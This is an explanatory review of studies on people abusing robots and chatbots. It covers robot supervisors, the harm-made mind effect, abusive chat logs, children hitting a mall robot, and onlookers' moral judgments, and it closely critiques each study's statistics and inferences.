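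In the first study, 179 students at an Asian university took a football quiz and played a football simulation, both designed so that they could not tell how well they were doing. A robot supervisor then told them they had done very badly, in front of a partner who was secretly working for the researchers. In the second study, 164 students watched the robot criticise the partner instead. At the end, each student could turn a knob, on a scale from 1 to 7, to divert power away from the robot. According to the instructions, the top setting would put the robot into a state like a coma.

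Some students had a robot supervisor called Paul, with an animated face and a human voice. The others had the same robot with a blank screen, a mechanical voice and the name Robot 17,541. Students supervised by Paul attributed more agency to robots. Those who attributed more agency found the supervisor's criticism more abusive, and those who found it more abusive took away more power.

Yam and colleagues concluded that making a robot humanlike can backfire, and wrote in their subtitle that workers are "more spiteful to robot supervisors that seem more human". Yet the students with Paul, the humanlike robot, were hardly more spiteful than the others. The correlation between having Paul and retaliating was 0.01 in the first study and 0.07 in the second, where 0 means no relationship. The effect appears only when the researchers multiply the estimated effects of each step together, and it is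 then 0.08 and 0.04 points on the seven-point scale. They also manipulated only the first step, the robot's design, so the later steps are correlations with the same weakness as the one from 2018.

The correlations are still interesting because they run opposite to those of 2018. Students who attributed more agency to robots retaliated more, while belief in robots' capacity to feel had no clear relationship with retaliation. Provocation could explain the difference, since it makes sense to punish an insult only if the offender meant it. The difference could also depend on which mental capacities people attribute to robots. The questionnaire that Keijsers and Bartneck cite in the 2018 paper combines thinking and feeling in one score, so if perceived feelings protect a robot and perceived intentions provoke aggression, the score would mix the two effects. But Yam and colleagues asked what robots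 in general can do, so their scores may reflect students' beliefs about technology more than their views of the robot in front of them.

### Does harming a robot change the mind people see in it?

Ward, Olsen and Wegner reported in 2013 that readers attributed more mind to a robot, or to a patient in a vegetative state, when someone harmed them on purpose. They called this effect the harm-made mind. Their explanation is that people think of a wrong as one party making another suffer, so when they see a wrong, they assume the victim can suffer. When the victim was a fully conscious person, harm led readers to attribute less mind to them.

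In Küster and Swiderska's *Seeing the mind of robots* (2020), 253 participants each saw a picture of a human or robotic avatar's face, with or without a burn, while a hand held out either a taser or a flower. Participants attributed more mind to the burned faces, but the difference was small for the robot. On a seven-point scale, they rated the burned robot 2.28 and the unburned robot 2.00 when the hand held a taser, and 2.42 and 2.26 when it held a flower. The object in the hand had no significant effect on mind attribution.

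The taser did raise scores on a separate measure of dehumanisation. However, that measure included items about treating the victim as an object, and participants may have been describing the attacker's attitude instead of their own.

Wieringa and colleagues also found the harm-made mind effect in their two preregistered experiments, in which 429 and 677 participants read about a scientist who either stabbed a robot's sensors with a scalpel or looked after it. The researchers expected a stronger effect for a robot that could detect and simulate emotions, but found no evidence of one. They also reported a direct effect, in which harm lowered mind attribution. This is hard to interpret because it was estimated with perceived pain held constant, and the capacity for pain is itself part of having a mind.

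If abusers react as these onlookers did, the harm-made mind effect cannot explain the 2018 correlation, because it would have led the rudest participants to see more mind in the robot, and they saw less.

Kindness might explain the 2018 result better. Küster and Swiderska cite a 2017 paper, *We perceive a mind in a robot when we help it*, in which participants saw more mind in a robot after imagining that they had helped it. These participants were thinking about their own behaviour, so they were more like the participants in the 2018 experiment. If being kind to a robot makes it seem more capable of thought and feeling, the polite participants in 2018 could have given it higher scores because they had been polite. The rude participants' scores would then have been lower than theirs, even if nobody's view of the robot's mind had affected how they treated it.

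## Evidence from chat logs, interviews and onlookers, and how researchers received the study

In the experiments described so far, a researcher arranged every encounter and often supplied the unkind options. People also abuse machines unprompted, and chatbot logs record what they type.

### Insults to chatbots

Chat logs contain a good deal of abuse. De Angeli and Brahnam (2008), in *I hate you! Disinhibition with virtual partners*, analysed the vocabulary of spontaneous conversations with Jabberwacky, a chatbot that won the 2005 Loebner prize for humanlike conversation. They suspected that research supporting the Media Equation too often left out users' nastier responses. About 10% of the word stems reflected abusive language, and about 11% of the sample dealt with hard-core sex. Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Rieser (2021), in *ConvAbuse*, studied abuse of three systems, including a social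 chatbot and one built for practical tasks. The aggression was more often sexual than in the datasets researchers commonly use to study abusive language.

In 2021 Keijsers, Eyssel and Bartneck studied 283 conversations with Cleverbot, an online chatbot that replies with things earlier users have typed. Users made more aggressive and sexual comments in conversations where Cleverbot's behaviour seemed more humanlike.

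Keijsers and Bartneck cite the manual for a program that counts words in categories such as anger, swearing and sex, a guide to measuring how well people agree when they code the same text, and an explanation of a statistical method for analysing counts. Human readers therefore probably judged at least part of the conversations, most likely how humanlike Cleverbot was, and the researchers probably related those judgments to the number of hostile or sexual remarks.

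This does not necessarily contradict the 2018 result, in which participants who saw less mind in the robot were more aggressive. Those participants reported how much mind they saw, but the logs do not record whether Cleverbot's users attributed a mind to it. Users could have enjoyed a humanlike conversation while being certain that the program did not think.

Even two direct questions about a robot's mind can get rather different answers. Koban and Banks (2023), in *It feels, therefore it is*, reanalysed six studies in which 967 people rated a humanoid robot's mental capacities and then said, yes or no, whether it had a mind. People who thought the robot could feel emotions were more likely to say yes, though the link was only moderate. Thinking it could reason about people and morality did not predict the answer.

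A fairer comparison is with the 2018 finding that the robot's design did not by itself predict aggression. The two studies disagree on this point, but Keijsers and Bartneck varied the design of an animated robot, while Cleverbot varied in what it said. A chatbot that flirts or argues back seems more human and also gives users more to respond to.

Keijsers, Eyssel and Bartneck warn that they cannot infer a cause because they manipulated no variables. With Cleverbot, the abuse could easily have produced the humanlikeness rather than resulted from it. Cleverbot recycles human replies, so a user who insults it may get back something that a person once typed in response to an insult, which will sound human. The logs are better evidence that people insult chatbots without encouragement from a researcher than of why they do it.

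### Asking children why they did it

Tatsuya Nomura and colleagues observed a robot in a Japanese shopping mall for 13 days and interviewed children whose abuse of it was serious and involved physical contact. They obtained 23 valid interviews, with children aged five to nine. Most of the children were curious about how the robot would react or simply enjoyed abusing it.

Of these children, 74% (17) called the robot humanlike and 13% (3) called it machine-like, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Children Beating Up Robot Inspires New Escape Maneuver System*. About half believed that the robot could perceive what they were doing to it. IEEE Spectrum makes the stronger claim that half thought their behaviour was "stressful or painful" for the robot, which doesn't follow, since a robot could detect a blow without suffering from it.

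These answers are some evidence against the view that people must see a robot as mindless before they can abuse it. The rival idea, that a bully wants a victim who reacts, fits them better. But someone can be curious about a reaction without wanting to humiliate, as a child might be who kicks a vending machine to see what happens.

The interviews also lack a comparison group, because Nomura's team spoke only to children who had abused the robot and not to the many who walked past it or played with it nicely. Seeing a robot as human would seem to discourage abuse if 95% of the gentle children had called it humanlike, but to encourage it if only 40% had. The 74% figure is itself uncertain, because with 23 children the 95% confidence interval runs from about 54% to 87%. Small children may also say whatever they think an adult wants to hear when that adult has just watched them misbehave.

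### Watching a robot suffer, and fight back

Onlookers are easier to study than abusers, and researchers can show them far worse treatment than an ethics board would let anyone carry out. Bartneck and Keijsers took this approach in *The morality of abusing a robot*. They wanted a human comparison because an empathy score of 3.07 out of 5 for a robot is hard to interpret without knowing what a person would score.

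They found one in a parody by the video studio Corridor Digital, in which engineers torment a humanoid Atlas robot until it turns on them. The robot was a computer animation laid over the movements of a human actor, so the studio also had footage of the same abuse with a human victim. Bartneck and Keijsers cut each version into 16 clips. In the first 14, the bullies insult, taunt, kick or shoot the victim, and in the last two the victim fights back. Each participant saw only one version and rated every clip on a seven-point scale from "forbidden" to "required".

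Viewers rated the abuse 2.40 on average when the victim was human and 2.53 when it was a robot, both between "unacceptable" and "frowned upon". The difference was not significant (p = 0.275), and Bartneck and Keijsers concluded that people considered abusing a robot as immoral as abusing a human. Their figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.10 to 0.36 points for the difference, so viewers may have been slightly more lenient about the robot, but probably not by much.

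Two features of the study weaken the evidence for this equality. First, the researchers recruited 166 people but excluded 39 who had seen the video before or found it unrealistic, and those 39 were less inclined to anthropomorphise things in general. With them included, the gap grew to 0.20 points and came closer to significance (p = 0.076). Second, nobody rated both victims, so some viewers may have judged the robot clips by a laxer standard, such as how people normally treat machines.

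The difference was clearer in the clips where the victim fought back. Viewers rated the acceptability of the human's retaliation 3.74 and the robot's 2.99, although the movements were identical. The gap disappeared once the researchers accounted for how abusive viewers found the retaliation. This explains little, because calling retaliation abusive is nearly the same as calling it unacceptable.

Bartneck and Keijsers speculate that people grant robots protection from harm but no right to defend themselves, much as they do with animals. They compare this with an earlier study of children and a robot called Robovie, in which just over half of the 15-year-olds thought it wrong to hurt the robot by locking it in a closet or eventually crushing it, but fewer than one in ten objected to people owning and selling it. People may also expect a robot to stay rational when provoked, or may be influenced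 by films in which robots rebel.

The researchers also argue that viewers condemned the abuse because the robot seemed human, not because they thought bullying was wrong whoever the victim was. They infer this because viewers judged the robot and the human differently for fighting back. This reasoning is hard to follow, because anyone who saw the robot as human should have excused its retaliation as readily as the human's. Participants' answers to a mind attribution questionnaire might have helped to settle the matter, but the paper reports only that the questionnaire was reliable.

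In another study, the robot's shape did seem to matter. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Whether We Care, How We Reason*, showed each of 201 people one of three online videos. Those who watched people laugh at, kick and push a two-legged robot were about 1.1 points angrier than those who watched somebody pull the legs off a spider-like one. But the videos also differed in other ways, and some viewers thought the leg-pulling was a test of how many legs the robot could lose and still walk. Viewers of the two-legged robots often judged the attacker, and one asked, "If you bully a machine, would you bully a child?"

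### Do people praise kindness to robots?

In *Virtue and Vice in our relationship with robots* (2021), the philosopher Robert Sparrow holds that cruelty to a robot is a real vice but sees no reason to praise kindness to one. Bartneck and three colleagues, two of them also at Canterbury, drew on this view to predict that ordinary people would condemn cruelty to robots more strongly than they would praise kindness.

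For *Ethical Asymmetry in Human-Robot Interaction*, Wang, Bartneck and colleagues (2026) wrote 40 short stories about people dealing with robots, with behaviour at ten levels from very bad to very good. Each of 146 American participants read four stories from a single level. They rated the character of the person in each story on four virtues (prudence, justice, courage and temperance) and then rated how permissible the action was.

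The researchers did not find the asymmetry. Their main evidence is that the relation between permissibility and virtue was best described by a cubic curve, which is symmetrical. This alone doesn't show that praise and blame balance, because every cubic is symmetrical about its own midpoint, wherever on the scale that falls. The average ratings are more persuasive. Across the four virtues, people in the worst stories scored about 3.1 out of 10 and people in the best about 7.9, both about 2.4 points from the middle of the scale.

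However, the three questions used to rate permissibility had a reliability of only 0.288. Researchers usually want at least 0.7, and this much noise could hide an asymmetry. Scimex's press notice on the study, *Being kind to a robot makes you a good person*, mentions another limitation, that readers saw no particular robot and may have imagined different machines. A survey also cannot refute Sparrow's own claim, because he was writing about what deserves praise, not what people praise.

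### What onlookers can reveal about abusers

If most passers-by think that kicking a robot is shameful, someone who cares what they think has a reason not to do it, and a robot may be safer in a crowd. Onlookers' judgments also show that many people condemn robot abuse while insisting that robots feel nothing, as several of the viewers quoted by Yang and colleagues did.

The three onlooker studies are a poor guide to why abusers act as they do. Viewers aren't hitting the robot out of curiosity or to amuse friends, and they have nothing to excuse afterwards. People who attack robots are also a small minority, so researchers may learn little about them from the average opinion of a survey sample. The results with the toy robot Vector also suggest that people who condemn abuse won't necessarily behave well. None of the three studies therefore tests whether seeing less mind in a robot makes a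 person more likely to abuse it.

### How later researchers use the 2018 paper

Some researchers cite the paper for that claim. Koban and Banks write that a robot's mindful status "may determine whether individuals (or society, broadly) show benevolent or hostile behaviors", citing both the 2018 paper and *Pay Them No Mind*. They hedge with "may", but by writing "determine" they present a correlation as a cause. *Pay Them No Mind* is an odd source for the part about behaviour, given its null result with Vector. In its abstract, Keijsers and colleagues call the relationship between a robot's perceived mind and its right to protection "far from straightforward", which fairly qualifies their earlier title.

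In their 2020 paper, Bartneck and Keijsers cited the study more cautiously, as an example of an experiment that used abusive language as a proxy. Citing it this way doesn't depend on what caused the abuse.

Researchers looking for ways to deter abuse also cite *Mindless Robots get Bullied*, in works including *Expressing Anger with Robot for Tackling the Onset of Robot Abuse* and *"Please Be Nice"*, a 2024 paper on how robots should respond to users who bully them. Designers cannot infer from the 2018 correlation that a robot will be safer if it seems to have a mind. The engineers behind the Japanese mall robot tried a method that does not depend on people attributing a mind to the robot. According to IEEE Spectrum, when the robot calculated that it was in danger, it headed for a more crowded area or a taller person so that an adult could intervene.

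Two other papers that cite the study address questions it left open. *Power in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) examines power, which Keijsers and Bartneck had tried to manipulate with little success. In *What is robot abuse?* (2025), Andrea Rezzani and colleagues, including De Angeli of the Jabberwacky study, propose a "sociotechnical" definition, one that considers people and technology together. Researchers need a definition of this kind to decide whether a rude reply to an animated Nao belongs in the same category as a kick in a shopping mall.

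The July 2020 press coverage is about Keijsers and Bartneck's video study, not their 2018 experiment. In 1News' *Canterbury University study into robot mistreatment reveals key to better programming* (2020), Keijsers admits to feeling uneasy when the bullies smash a bottle on the robot's head, adding, "I know I should know better". According to the article, most people were just as disturbed by violence against the robot as by violence against the human. Bartneck and Keijsers asked participants how acceptable, violent, abusive and deliberately harmful the behaviour was, but not how much it disturbed them.
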